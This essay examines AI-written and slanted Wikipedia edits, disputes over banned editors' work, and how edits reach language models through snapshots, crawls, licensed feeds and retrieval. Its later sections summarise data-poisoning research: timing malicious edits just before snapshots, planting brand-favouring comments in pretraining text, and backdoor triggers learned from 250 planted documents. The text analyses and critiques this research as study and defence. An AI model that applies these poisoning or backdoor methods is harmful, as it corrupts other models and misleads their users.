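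Removing text unread saves a great deal of work if most of it is bad. In Wiki Education's review of flagged new articles, more than two-thirds failed verification. If two-thirds of the 60 Averton edits were also bad, reverting them all would remove 40 bad edits and 20 good ones. But if the editor had used a chatbot only to polish well-sourced paragraphs, and six edits had gone wrong, reverting everything would remove 54 good edits along with the six bad ones. The case for removing text unread is therefore much stronger for articles that a chatbot wrote from scratch than for light changes to existing ones.

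Blanket removal can also introduce slant. If one of the 60 edits had restored the missing university studies to the article on the road charge, reverting it would remove them again. And because volunteers choose which edits to revert first, a partisan volunteer could start with those that favour the other side and never finish. Anyone overseeing a clean-up should check that it covers all the edits that meet the conditions.

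### False accusations

The March guideline states that some people write like chatbots, and it requires more evidence than style alone before anyone imposes sanctions. It tells editors to consider the person's recent edits and whether the text complies with Wikipedia's core policies. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* lists some of the signs that volunteers look for, including frequent use of "moreover", words such as "breathtaking" and curly quotation marks. Many careful human writers would match all of these, and under the rule on immediate deletion, such signs are not enough by themselves to justify deleting a page.

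Such warnings do not prevent every accusation. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on a forum about online communities, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience says they were wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written. The editor complained to the Arbitration Committee and the Wikimedia Foundation's safety team, but neither upheld the complaint. This account gives one side of an unresolved dispute. It illustrates how an accusation can affect an editor, but not how often accusations are wrong.

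A false finding now does more harm than it did in 2025, because the editor can lose years of contributions as well as being blocked. Accusations could also become a tactic in arguments about content. An editor who dislikes a paragraph about the Averton charge may find it easier to say that a chatbot wrote it than to show that it gives the council too much space. The accused editor cannot easily disprove this, since detectors make errors in both directions. The best defence is usually to show where each claim appears in the sources, as Wiki Education asks its contributors to do.

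### How German Wikipedia differs

German Wikipedia's editors voted to ban AI-generated content in a ballot that closed on 15 February 2026, a month before the English edition's ban. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) gives the result as 208 to 108. That is 65.8% in favor, just under the two-thirds majority that several opponents thought such a far-reaching decision should need.

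The German ban also covers discussion pages, which even some supporters considered excessive. Editors may use a model to correct spelling and grammar, but they may not copy its other suggestions for phrasing. They also may not cite outside texts that are recognisably AI-generated or run AI tools that make changes without a person reviewing each one. As in the English edition, they may publish AI-assisted translations if they check them fully.

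Administrators can permanently block repeat offenders, but only on very clear evidence, and they should not block anyone when in doubt. This protects innocent editors but lets more AI text through. During the vote, one critic objected that nobody could enforce the ban without a way to detect AI text. English Wikipedia's presumptive removal requires less evidence, since it allows volunteers to remove edits that nobody has individually shown to be bad.

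The narrower German exception better limits the risk of slant. A model that only corrects spelling and grammar has less room to drop a qualification or an attribution, although models sometimes go beyond such an instruction. Both editions' translation exceptions carry a greater risk, because even a faithful translation keeps the original's choice of sources.

### Why slanted edits can pass

Wikipedia's essay on large language models lists algorithmic bias and a possible lack of neutrality among the reasons for the ban. However, editors mostly remove edits based on other evidence, such as invented citations, leftover chatbot phrases and a record of AI use. A sourced edit that a person has read and approved may show none of these signs, even if it slants the article.

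One edit turned the complaints of Averton's shopkeepers and hauliers into "Shopkeepers and hauliers opposed the charge." The ban forbids asking a chatbot to make that change to other people's sentences, because the exception covers only an editor's own writing. But the result is short, accurate and sourced, so other editors would have little reason to suspect a chatbot. Immediate deletion applies to whole pages, so it would not remove the edit. Presumptive removal would do so only if other editors had already caught the same person using AI elsewhere.

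The copyediting exception depends on the editor noticing what the model has changed. The guideline warns that a model can alter a text's meaning so that its sources no longer support it, and it bars the model from introducing content. Neither rule clearly covers omissions. If a chatbot deletes "partly because roadworks closed the high street" from a sentence about falling trade, it has added nothing, and the source still supports the claim that trade fell. An editor who looks only for additions and errors will approve the change.

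An editor who uses the exception should compare their own draft with the AI version and look for missing hedges, causes and names of speakers. Many people will not look that closely, since the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left most AI versions of their paragraphs unchanged. A reviewer cannot make this comparison later, because the revision history records only what the editor published, not the draft that went into the chatbot.

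A reviewer who finds a slanted paragraph can rely on the neutral point of view policy, which applies whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Evidence of AI use may justify removing the paragraph sooner, but if the problem is that it omits relevant university studies, it is better to cite those studies on the talk page and propose a sentence about them.

### Warnings before publication

The Wikimedia Foundation has concentrated on helping editors rather than policing them. Its AI strategy for 2025 to 2028, according to The Decoder, treats AI as a tool for research, finding errors and fighting vandalism. The foundation has also built Edit Check, a set of prompts that can appear during editing. For example, newcomers who add a passage without a citation are prompted to provide a source. The warning about text pasted from chatbots works similarly.

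Another prompt, Tone Check, uses a language model to detect promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective wording and suggests that the editor revise it. It might flag a sentence that calls the Averton charge "a cruel tax on the poor" in the article's own voice. It would probably not flag "Eleven shops closed in the first year of the charge", because the wording is neutral and the slant comes from a missing comparison.

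These prompts can save volunteers work and teach newcomers the rules before anyone reverts their edits. They could also make some slant harder to notice, because someone promoting a cause could remove the word "cruel" and still publish the same one-sided selection of facts.

### Edits that outlast a ban

Blocking an editor does not remove the text they have already published. Wikipedia's rules let anyone revert edits made in breach of a ban, but editors have to judge earlier edits one by one. The historian Shira Klein raised this problem in 2023, when the Arbitration Committee considered the dispute over Polish history and the Holocaust. In Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia's Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth*, Klein complained that the arbitrators had looked at editors' manners and ignored false content and the misuse of sources. Klein also thought they had banned someone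 who had brought in trustworthy scholarship. A ruling on conduct can therefore remove an editor whose text was sound and leave distorted text in place.

In January 2025, when Wikipedia's arbitrators barred several people from articles on Israel and the Palestinians, the ADL called on the site to undo banned editors' work. Its October 2026 report, *Damage Done*, claims that this never happened. The ADL had accused roughly 30 accounts of coordinating. Six of them had received topic bans and three had lost access to the whole site, but according to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), the ADL found no systematic review of their work.

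The report's main figure concerns one editor who is now banned from the site. The ynet journalist אדלסון (2026), in *טבח ה-7 באוקטובר, חמאס ומשפחת ביבס*, reports that researchers examined this person's edits to six articles: "Israel", "Hamas", "Zionism", "Jews", "Gaza war" and "October 7 attacks". Of the 382 edits they could check, 346 (91%) were still in place in August 2026.

As אדלסון points out, that figure shows that most of the edits survived, not that they were wrong. Some may have corrected dates or repaired links. Others may have survived because editors on both sides accepted them, which is plausible because these are some of Wikipedia's most closely watched pages. The figure would be more useful if compared with the survival rate for other experienced editors' work on the same six articles. If that rate were also about 90%, this one would not be unusual.

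The report's individual examples are stronger evidence. Three days after the October 7 attacks, an editor moved most of the material on Hamas's antisemitism, human shields and child combatants from the main article to one called "Criticism of Hamas". The main article was then getting nearly a million views a day, and the other only thousands. Editors often split long articles this way, and the practice is fair if the main article keeps a summary that gives the material as much weight as the sources do. To judge this move, a reviewer would need to compare what remained in the main article with good overviews of Hamas.

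In November 2023 the banned editor also removed about 24,400 characters from the article on the Gaza war, in two edits two days apart. The deleted text included evidence that attackers had bound and burned victims, and accounts of sexual violence. The ADL says the article now mentions these acts only briefly, as reported claims. That wording understates the evidence if reliable sources treat some of the acts as established, which reviewers can check source by source.

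Other figures in the report are weaker. The ADL identified 19 active accounts, eight from its original list and 11 new ones, and checked who had made the latest edit to each of 229 articles that at least two of them had edited. Israel National News reports that the 11 new accounts had made the latest edit to about 60% of the articles, while The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS* (2026) attributes the 60% to all 19. The latest edit may have changed only a comma, so it does not show who wrote the article. The researchers also chose articles that these accounts had worked on, which makes a high share more likely.

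Another account had edited "Zionism" 543 times, adding about 193,000 characters and removing about 188,000. These edits hardly changed the article's length, so a reviewer checking only its size would have missed how much text the account had replaced. But adding, removing and restoring the same paragraph raises both totals, and neither total shows which viewpoint the edits favored.

The Yeshiva World's article quotes no reply from the Foundation or the accused editors. The Foundation disputed the conclusions of the ADL's first report in 2025. A researcher whose work the ADL cited in that report wrote in The Forward that its methodology was faulty and that it made the research look more damning than it was. These criticisms came before *Damage Done* and do not address its count of surviving edits.

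The ADL wants the Foundation to audit the banned editors' work, verify the identities of people who edit sensitive subjects and end anonymous editing. Identity checks might expose some sockpuppets and paid editors, but they would not show whether a paragraph is balanced, and they could frighten honest volunteers away from dangerous subjects. In *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), Tech for Palestine, a campaign group on the other side of the dispute, already accuses the ADL and others of using surveillance to expose and intimidate editors.

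An audit is easier to justify. At 20 minutes per edit, one person could review all 382 edits in about 127 hours. Volunteers could start with large deletions from the most-read pages. They should mix in edits by other people and hide the usernames, so that reviewers judge each change by its sources rather than its author.

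## How an edit reaches a language model

When editors undo a slanted edit, they repair the article but not the copies that AI developers have made. Suppose someone deletes "compared with twelve the year before" from the sentence about Averton's closed shops on 10 March, and another editor restores the words on 31 March. In those three weeks, a developer could download the slanted version in a snapshot of Wikipedia, a web crawler could save it, a company could receive it through a licensed data feed, or a chatbot could look it up to answer a question.

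### Snapshots and short-lived edits

The Wikimedia Foundation regularly publishes full snapshots of Wikipedia, and developers generally train models on these instead of on live pages. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Foundation copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. On that schedule, the 20 March snapshot would include the Averton edit, and the restored words would not appear until the next one.

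An edit made at a random moment has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in one of these snapshots if it lasts an hour, and a 46% chance if it lasts a week. An edit that lasts three weeks will appear in at least one. A snapshot on 1 October 2026 would have included the rewritten section on the candidate Amish Shah, which editors undid a week later. But a developer may use only one snapshot for a model, and many reverted edits will not be in it.

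Carlini and colleagues studied whether someone could beat these odds to carry out data poisoning, which means planting text in a training corpus to change a model's behaviour. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but the Foundation copied articles on a public timetable and in a predictable order. A malicious edit made just before an article was copied could therefore remain in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverted it.

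The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They based this on the timing of past snapshots and 18 months of data on how quickly volunteers reverted edits, and did not edit any articles themselves. For 35 other language editions, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. These figures describe how exposed the articles were, not how much bad text the snapshots contain. They also don't account for blocks and limits on editing speed, which would probably keep a real attacker well below these percentages.

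Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. The Foundation could copy articles in random order, so that nobody could predict when it would copy a particular one. It could also hold each snapshot back and apply corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Extending the time for review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots. The maintainers of six image datasets did add the checks that the paper recommended against a different attack.

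Neither defence would do much against slant, because both depend on volunteers noticing the bad edit. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradual changes that look valid to a reviewer could still get through. The Averton edit reached a snapshot without special timing, and a series of small, footnoted edits might stay up for years.

### Web crawls and copied articles

An edit can also enter a training corpus through a web crawl, which may pick up the article or another site's copy of it. Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 76% of the text in the main training stage of Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the model's training data in unusual detail.

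Its developers started with 252.6 billion documents from crawls up to the end of 2024. Removing spam, very short pages, text in other languages and similar material left about 39 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. So if a hundred sites copied the Averton article, they would not have a hundred times the influence of a single copy.

When several pages were nearly identical, the developers kept the one with the latest crawl date. This usually helps a repaired article replace an older version, but the crawl date is when the crawler visited the page, not when someone wrote the text. Suppose the crawler saves the repaired Averton article on 2 April and an outdated, slanted copy on another site on 5 April. Because they differ by only six words, the program would probably treat them as near-copies and keep the slanted one.

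Most text that people add to the web never reaches a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated adding comments to saved web pages, then ran the pages through processing steps like those used for Olmo 3. The comment survived conversion to plain text on 72% of the pages that accepted comments, and 5.5% of the pages where it survived then passed the filters. Because only 3.4% of pages had comment sections, planted text would end up in about 0.13% of all pages. Copies of encyclopedia articles may survive more often, since they are mostly continuous prose.

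Even 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages is about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributed to Olmo 3's data. Someone can therefore influence training data without editing Wikipedia, and a curator who checks only Wikipedia will miss most of the exposed text.

### Wikipedia's share of the training text

Developers measure text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model learns to predict. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, the published figures show how upweighting works:

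1. The developers had about 499 billion tokens, of which 3 billion came from English Wikipedia. Its natural share was therefore 3 ÷ 499, or 0.6%.
2. They drew 3% of the training text from Wikipedia, five times its natural share.
3. Training used 300 billion tokens, so about 9 billion came from Wikipedia. That is three passes through a source of 3 billion tokens. The paper gives 3.4, because the other published figures are approximate.
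4. Common Crawl supplied 60% of the training text, or 180 billion tokens out of the 410 billion available. That is 0.44 of a pass.

On average, GPT-3 trained on a sentence from Wikipedia nearly eight times as often as on a sentence from the web crawl. Brown and colleagues accepted that the model might fit the repeated texts slightly too closely, in exchange for better training data.

Other developers gave Wikipedia different weights. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) sets its weight at 2%, so that the model Gopher would go through it once. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) gives it 4.8%. *LLaMA* (2023) reports 4.5% for Meta's first LLaMA models, taken from 20 language editions. The Olmo 3 figures below cover its main training stage and include Wikibooks, a sister site of free textbooks.

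| Model | Year of paper | Wikipedia's share of training tokens | Average passes through Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3% | 3.4 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 2% | 1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 4.8% | 3.2 |
| LLaMA | 2023 | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Dolma 3, the collection of text used to train Olmo 3, contains 9.97 billion documents. Wikipedia and Wikibooks account for 6.67 million of them (0.067%) and for an even smaller share of the tokens. The developers did not give this text extra weight, and more than a third of the documents were not used in the main training stage. The developers did give extra weight to computer code and mathematical web pages, using three to four and a half times as many tokens of these as the collection contained.

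Wikipedia's share of training data has fallen largely because corpora have grown. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia make up 6% of a small research corpus. Dolma 3 contains almost the same amount of Wikipedia, plus more than nine trillion other tokens. Wikipedia's share fell by a factor of about 75 between GPT-3 and Olmo 3, while the number of Wikipedia tokens used in training fell only from about 9 billion to 2.5 billion.

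The 0.04% figure may understate Wikipedia's role in Olmo 3, because it leaves out a later, shorter training stage where the developers thought small but valuable sources were better used. The overall share is also a poor guide to Wikipedia's share of the text on any one subject. A model may train on millions of pages about the US Congress but only a handful about Averton's road charge, and the Wikipedia article could be one of the most detailed of these.

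### Filters that favour text like Wikipedia's

Wikipedia can also affect which other pages developers keep in the training data. Developers select pages using programs called quality filters, which learn from examples of good text. If those examples come from Wikipedia, the filters are more likely to keep pages that resemble it.

Brown and colleagues trained such a filter for GPT-3. Their examples of good text included Wikipedia, books and a curated set of web pages, and the filter scored other pages from 0 to 1 for similarity to them. A random draw then decided whether each page stayed, so that some unusual pages would survive. Under the published rule, the chance of keeping a page was:

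1 ÷ (2 − score)⁹

A page with a score of 1 always stayed. The chance of staying was 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for a score of 0.5 and 0.2% for a score of 0. A moderate difference in style could therefore greatly change that chance.

LLaMA's developers, Touvron and colleagues, used Wikipedia to filter web pages in two ways. *Dolma* (2024) explains that one filter measured how predictable a page's words were to a simple language model, as a sign of how closely the page resembled Wikipedia. The developers then trained another program to tell pages that Wikipedia cites from randomly chosen ones, and discarded pages that did not look like cited sources. The footnotes Wikipedia editors chose therefore helped determine which other websites LLaMA learned from.

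Such filters could slant a corpus without anyone intending it. The Averton council's report on the road charge probably reads more like an encyclopedia or a cited source than an angry discussion among shopkeepers on a local forum does, so a filter might keep the report and drop the discussion, even if both contain accurate information. This is an inference from how the filters work, and the slant would be smaller if the shopkeepers had also published a formal report.

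A single edit has almost no influence by this route. *RedPajama* (2024), which rebuilt LLaMA's corpus, found 38 million links in English Wikipedia and downloaded 300,000 of the linked pages to train its filter. DFRLab later counted 133 links to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. If those had been among the 38 million, a random selection of 300,000 would have included about one. A habit shared by thousands of editors, such as relying on the same few newspapers, would be much more likely to affect the filter.

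Some developers use text other than Wikipedia as their model of good writing. The filter for Olmo 3 was trained on instructions and answers, plain-language explanations, and conversations with chatbots, so it favours text that resembles a helpful answer over text that resembles an encyclopedia article.

### Licensed feeds from Wikimedia Enterprise

Companies can also get Wikipedia's text through Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial service the Foundation developed for large users. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, alongside Google and several smaller organisations. The list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, or separate companies that use the service for training from those that use it to answer questions.

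The service can send the latest version of an article on request, provide a whole language edition that it updates every hour, or stream changes as they happen. A customer could therefore receive the Averton edit within an hour. The correction on 31 March would arrive just as quickly, but it would not change a model the customer had already trained.

Wikimedia Enterprise also gives customers information they can use to judge an edit. Its *New API Features April 2023* (2023) describes data about the editor and the version, such as whether the editor has advanced rights. The service later added a score that estimates how likely volunteers are to revert the edit. In the example in its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, an edit has an estimated 74% chance of being reverted, and a customer can take the new text anyway or wait for the next version. Waiting is similar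 to the holding period that Carlini and colleagues proposed, except that each customer decides whether to wait.

The score is less useful for finding slant. It predicts which edits volunteers will revert, so it is likely to be low for the polite, sourced edits they often miss. Wikimedia Enterprise advertises tools to help detect "inaccurate or biased information" in its data, but its *What are Credibility Signals* cautions that this information about edits is not a judgement of their accuracy, truth or quality.

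### Retrieval compared with training

An edit can reach a chatbot's users much sooner through retrieval than through training. El Louadi's *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate that a new Wikipedia article appears in Google's results after about 15 minutes. A change to an existing article may take longer to appear if the search tool relies on a saved copy.

Someone who asks a chatbot on 15 March about Averton's shops might therefore learn that eleven closed but not that twelve had closed the year before. After 31 March, the chatbot should give the full comparison once it fetches the repaired article. It could still find the slanted sentence on a site that copied the old version.

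| Route | Typical delay | After editors repair the article |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot used for training | Months or years | The old snapshot and any model trained on it do not change |
| Web crawl used for training | Months or years | The old text may remain in the crawl or on a copied page |
| Licensed feed | Up to an hour to reach the customer | The repair arrives equally fast, but trained models do not change |
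| Retrieval | Minutes to days | The effect ends when the chatbot fetches the repaired text |

The delay between copying Wikipedia and publishing a paper on the model trained on it varies widely. LLaMA's developers used Wikipedia snapshots from June to August 2022 and published their paper in February 2023. Olmo 3 used a copy from March 2023, more than two and a half years before its paper appeared. A short-lived edit from March 2023 could therefore be in Olmo 3's training data years after it was removed from Wikipedia. An edit from 2024 could not enter through that copy, though a web crawl might have picked it up.

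Through retrieval, an edit affects only answers for which the chatbot fetches the edited page. An edit in the training data could affect answers even when the chatbot does not search, but everything else the model learned about the subject can weaken its effect. Retrieval is also easier to check when the chatbot names its source, because a reader can open the article and its revision history.

Wikimedia wants the law to require such credit. On 29 October 2026 it asked a US court for permission to file a brief in the copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. In the brief, Wikimedia argues that training on copied text is probably fair use, which needs no permission, but that reproducing retrieved pages in answers probably is not (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). Chatbots that reproduce Wikipedia's pages would then have to follow its licence,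 which requires credit. The judge had not decided whether to accept the brief when Rijo's article appeared on 2 November.

It is uncertain how often chatbots rely on Wikipedia. Wikimedia Enterprise stated in January 2026 that its knowledge "powers generative AI chatbots", but gave no citation rate. Citation counts would leave out answers that use an article without crediting it, and would not show which sentences in an answer came from the article.

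### What developers do not disclose

A reviewer who finds an old slanted edit usually can't tell whether a particular commercial model trained on it. To find out, the reviewer would need the date of the Wikipedia copy, the number of passes through it, and the rules for filtering text and removing duplicates. *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) states that reports on leading models often leave out their data sources and the weight given to each.

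Meta disclosed less about its use of Wikipedia in 2024 than in 2023. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues reported Wikipedia's share of the training text, how many times the model went through it, and the months of the snapshots. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divided the training text only into general knowledge (50%), mathematics and reasoning (25%), computer code (17%) and text in other languages (8%), so an outsider can't work out Wikipedia's share.

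Researchers have found indirect ways to estimate what developers don't disclose about their training data. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) examines tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from sample text, adding the most common combinations of characters first, so the order of the vocabulary contains clues about the sample. The paper estimates that 39% of the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5's. However, developers may train the model on a different mixture of text.

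*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) uses a model's output instead. The researchers started a model from a random token, let it generate text, and used a classifier to sort the results by likely source, including Wikipedia. On models with known training mixtures, this gave rough estimates of each source's share. Such an estimate might show that a model was trained heavily on Wikipedia, but not whether the developer copied the Averton article before or after 31 March.

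## Testing whether edits change what models say

Even if a slanted edit enters a model's training data, it may not noticeably change the model's answers. The model may have learned about the same subject from thousands of other pages, and later training may weaken the edit's influence. Researchers have looked for such effects in a real editing campaign, in models they trained on planted text, and in chatbots that retrieve propaganda from the web. None has yet measured whether a sourced but slanted Wikipedia edit changes a chatbot's answers.

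### The Pro-Animal Wikipedians

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) is the study closest to the question of whether edits change what models say. It concerns the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare to articles on fast-food chains, supermarkets, politicians and related subjects. The group recorded 125 edits to 115 articles. People organised and made these edits, and the study doesn't report any use of AI to write the text.

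According to the paper, the edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's policies but "deliberately foreground animal welfare". A reviewer who checked the footnotes would presumably approve the edits. The researchers did not examine whether the edits gave animal welfare undue weight.

The researchers used data attribution, which estimates how much a given training document affects a model's predictions. Training on a passage slightly changes the model's internal numbers. Their first method, TrackStar, calculates the change that a passage would cause and the change that a question would cause, and gives the passage a high score if the two changes are in similar directions. Training on a high-scoring passage should therefore make the model better at predicting text like the question.

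The researchers took 36 animal welfare sections from the edited articles and paired each with a section on another subject from the same article, such as a company's history. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model to score all 72 sections against 80 questions about animal welfare. On average, 68% of the five top-scoring sections for each question came from the campaign. For 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, the figure was 51.7%, about what chance would produce.

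The second method, MAGIC, works backwards through a whole training run to estimate how much worse the model would predict a text if a given document had been left out. In Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025), these estimates were almost perfect for removing 1% of the training data and less accurate for removing 20%.

For this experiment, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, giving the already trained model extra training on 118 passages from the campaign and 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles. They repeated the training five times with the documents in different orders. In all five runs, the ten most influential documents for the animal welfare questions were campaign edits. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten were campaign edits, about as many as expected by chance.

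In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the campaign passages and another on the random ones. They measured each copy's perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8.4 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 8.4 equally likely tokens.

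| Model | Perplexity on campaign text | Perplexity on random Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on campaign text | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on random text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The paper's headline figure, a 32% improvement, compares 8.4 with 12.4. The improvement over the untouched model is 29%.

### What the campaign study supports

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a small campaign "measurably shapes how language models handle the topics those edits address". The experiments support the weaker claim that training a model on text about animal welfare makes it better at predicting such text. Almost any text would produce the same effect, and the last column of the table shows it for random text, where fine-tuning cut perplexity by 26%.

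The main problem is that the second and third experiments compared campaign edits with passages on unrelated subjects, which could hardly help a model predict a sentence about cage-free eggs. An egg producer's press release defending its cages might have scored just as highly as the campaign's criticism of them. The study therefore can't show that the campaign's framing had any effect, or even that its edits had more effect than other text on the subject would have.

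The first experiment has a better control, because both sections in each pair came from the same article. But it also compared animal welfare with other subjects, and a simple keyword search would probably have put the animal welfare sections first too. A high TrackStar score does not show that Llama had trained on the edit, since the program can score a passage the model has never seen. Chang and colleagues, who introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), applied it to the 365 million passages on which they had trained their models, while Brazilek and colleagues ranked only 72 sections against each other.

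The researchers decided against using the earlier versions of the edited articles as controls because those versions shared names and some subject matter with the edits, which would have made the two groups harder to separate. That harder comparison is the useful one for studying slant. The paper suggests that future work use animal welfare text by other writers.

Another weakness of the perplexity test is that some of the improvement may be memorisation. According to the abstract, the researchers measured the improvement on "held-out" text, meaning text kept out of training. But the methods section describes testing each model on both sets of passages, including the set it had just been trained on, and mentions no separate test set.

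No one tested how the models answer questions, a gap the paper acknowledges. A model that predicts criticism of a restaurant chain more accurately may not criticise the chain more often, just as a reader can learn to anticipate a newspaper's opinions without sharing them.

Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and Brazilek to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, where the team did the research. The paper lists Navas as an independent researcher, though its disclosure statement describes the authors as affiliated with animal welfare research organisations. The paper also recommends Wikipedia editing to other advocacy groups as a cheap way to influence AI. These affiliations and this recommendation are reasons to want an independent replication, though they don't make the measurements wrong. The paper replaces the names of companies and politicians with labels such as "Restaurant A",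 so readers can't look up the edits in Wikipedia's revision histories without asking the researchers for the data.

The most influential campaign edits contained specific commitments, dates and names. This result doesn't depend on the unrelated controls, because it compares campaign edits with each other. For example, a section about a restaurant group's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, and a charity's complaint about its slow progress, reached the top ten in four of the five runs. Vague statements of a politician's position rarely did. If this also holds for full training, the edits that affect models most may be precise, well-sourced ones that easily pass a citation check.

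### The claim about dilution

The campaign's text would make up a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless estimate that its effect in the largest models would be only two to five times weaker than in their experiments. They start with a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 15 times the one trillion they assume for their small model. They then assume that developers give Wikipedia three times its natural weight and that the model goes through it three times:

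15 ÷ (3 × 3) ≈ 1.7

This calculation probably counts the same thing twice, because extra weight usually causes the extra passes. GPT-3's developers gave Wikipedia five times its natural share, which resulted in about three passes in total. With three passes, the dilution would be 15 ÷ 3, or 5. Some developers give Wikipedia no extra weight. Olmo 3's main training stage made only 0.68 of a pass, so the same formula gives a dilution of about 22.

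A bigger problem with the starting point is that the effects Brazilek and colleagues measured with MAGIC and perplexity came from fine-tuning on a few hundred documents at most, not from training on a trillion tokens. Campaign passages made up half of the documents in the MAGIC experiment and all of those used to train the campaign model in the perplexity experiment. If the 118 campaign passages average 300 tokens each, they total 35,400 tokens, and even nine passes over them would make up about 0.000002% of a 15-trillion-token run. That share is more than 20 million times smaller than in the MAGIC experiment. A text's influence need not fall as fast as its share, but no measurement in the study shows that it falls only two to five times.

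The paper also argues that news reports, press releases and charities' websites contain the same facts and so would reinforce the edits. That may well be true, but it weakens the case that the edits matter. If a model would learn about a broken promise on caged hens from twenty other pages, removing the Wikipedia passage would change little.

Finally, the paper states that the edits have "already shaped" the leading models. Developers probably trained those models on some version of the articles, but not necessarily one that included the edits, and they seldom reveal the date of the copy they used.

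### Planted comments about brands

Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch on text containing planted claims, which is much closer to how an edit would reach a real model. They studied comments that someone might leave on ordinary websites. Their estimate that such comments could reach 0.13% of pages assumes that someone comments on every page that allows it, so an actual campaign would reach far fewer. The comments' share of the text would be even smaller. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so if a typical page has 1,000 words, comments on 0.13% of pages would make up about 0.005% of the words.

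To measure the effect of planted text, the researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text mixed with claims that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. Then they checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Without planted text, the largest model preferred the favoured brand 52.5% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

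| Planted share of training tokens | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, even the smallest dose had a clear effect. Instruction tuning, which chatbots go through before people use them, removed most of that effect. The remaining differences are small and may be partly due to chance, since the middle dose had a slightly larger effect than the highest one. Smaller models kept more of the bias. At 65 million parameters, the highest dose added 18.6 points before instruction tuning and 7.4 after.

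The format of the planted text also mattered. The figures above are for claims written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, the largest model's preference rose by 18.2 points before instruction tuning but was 0.3 points below normal afterwards. Encyclopedia articles also lack these labels, so this result may be a better guide to Wikipedia edits.

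These claims were far blunter than slanted encyclopedia text, and they appeared far more often in the training data. The researchers trained the largest model on about 52 billion tokens, so a dose of 0.1% is about 52 million tokens. They drew that text from 40 questions and answers for each pair of brands. If each was about 50 tokens long, it appeared about 26,000 times. A typical Wikipedia sentence might appear a few times, plus any copies on other sites that remain after duplicates are removed.

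The test also matched the planted text closely. The model repeatedly read that Citroen was better than Renault, and the researchers then measured whether it preferred Citroen. The Averton article makes no such claim after "compared with twelve the year before" is removed. To be affected, a model would have to learn from the shorter sentence that the charge hurt trade, and then express that view when answering questions worded quite differently.

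The experiment suggests that planted opinions can survive a common form of processing, in which some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, about two-thirds of the brand claims kept their meaning after rewriting, while planted gibberish did not survive. A slanted paragraph might also keep its slant, though the researchers did not test that.

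### Why a hidden trigger is easier to plant than an opinion

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in which a trigger, a particular string of characters, came just before random gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. With 100, the attack failed. This widely quoted result covers only gibberish after a trigger, so it does not show that a handful of documents can control any model.

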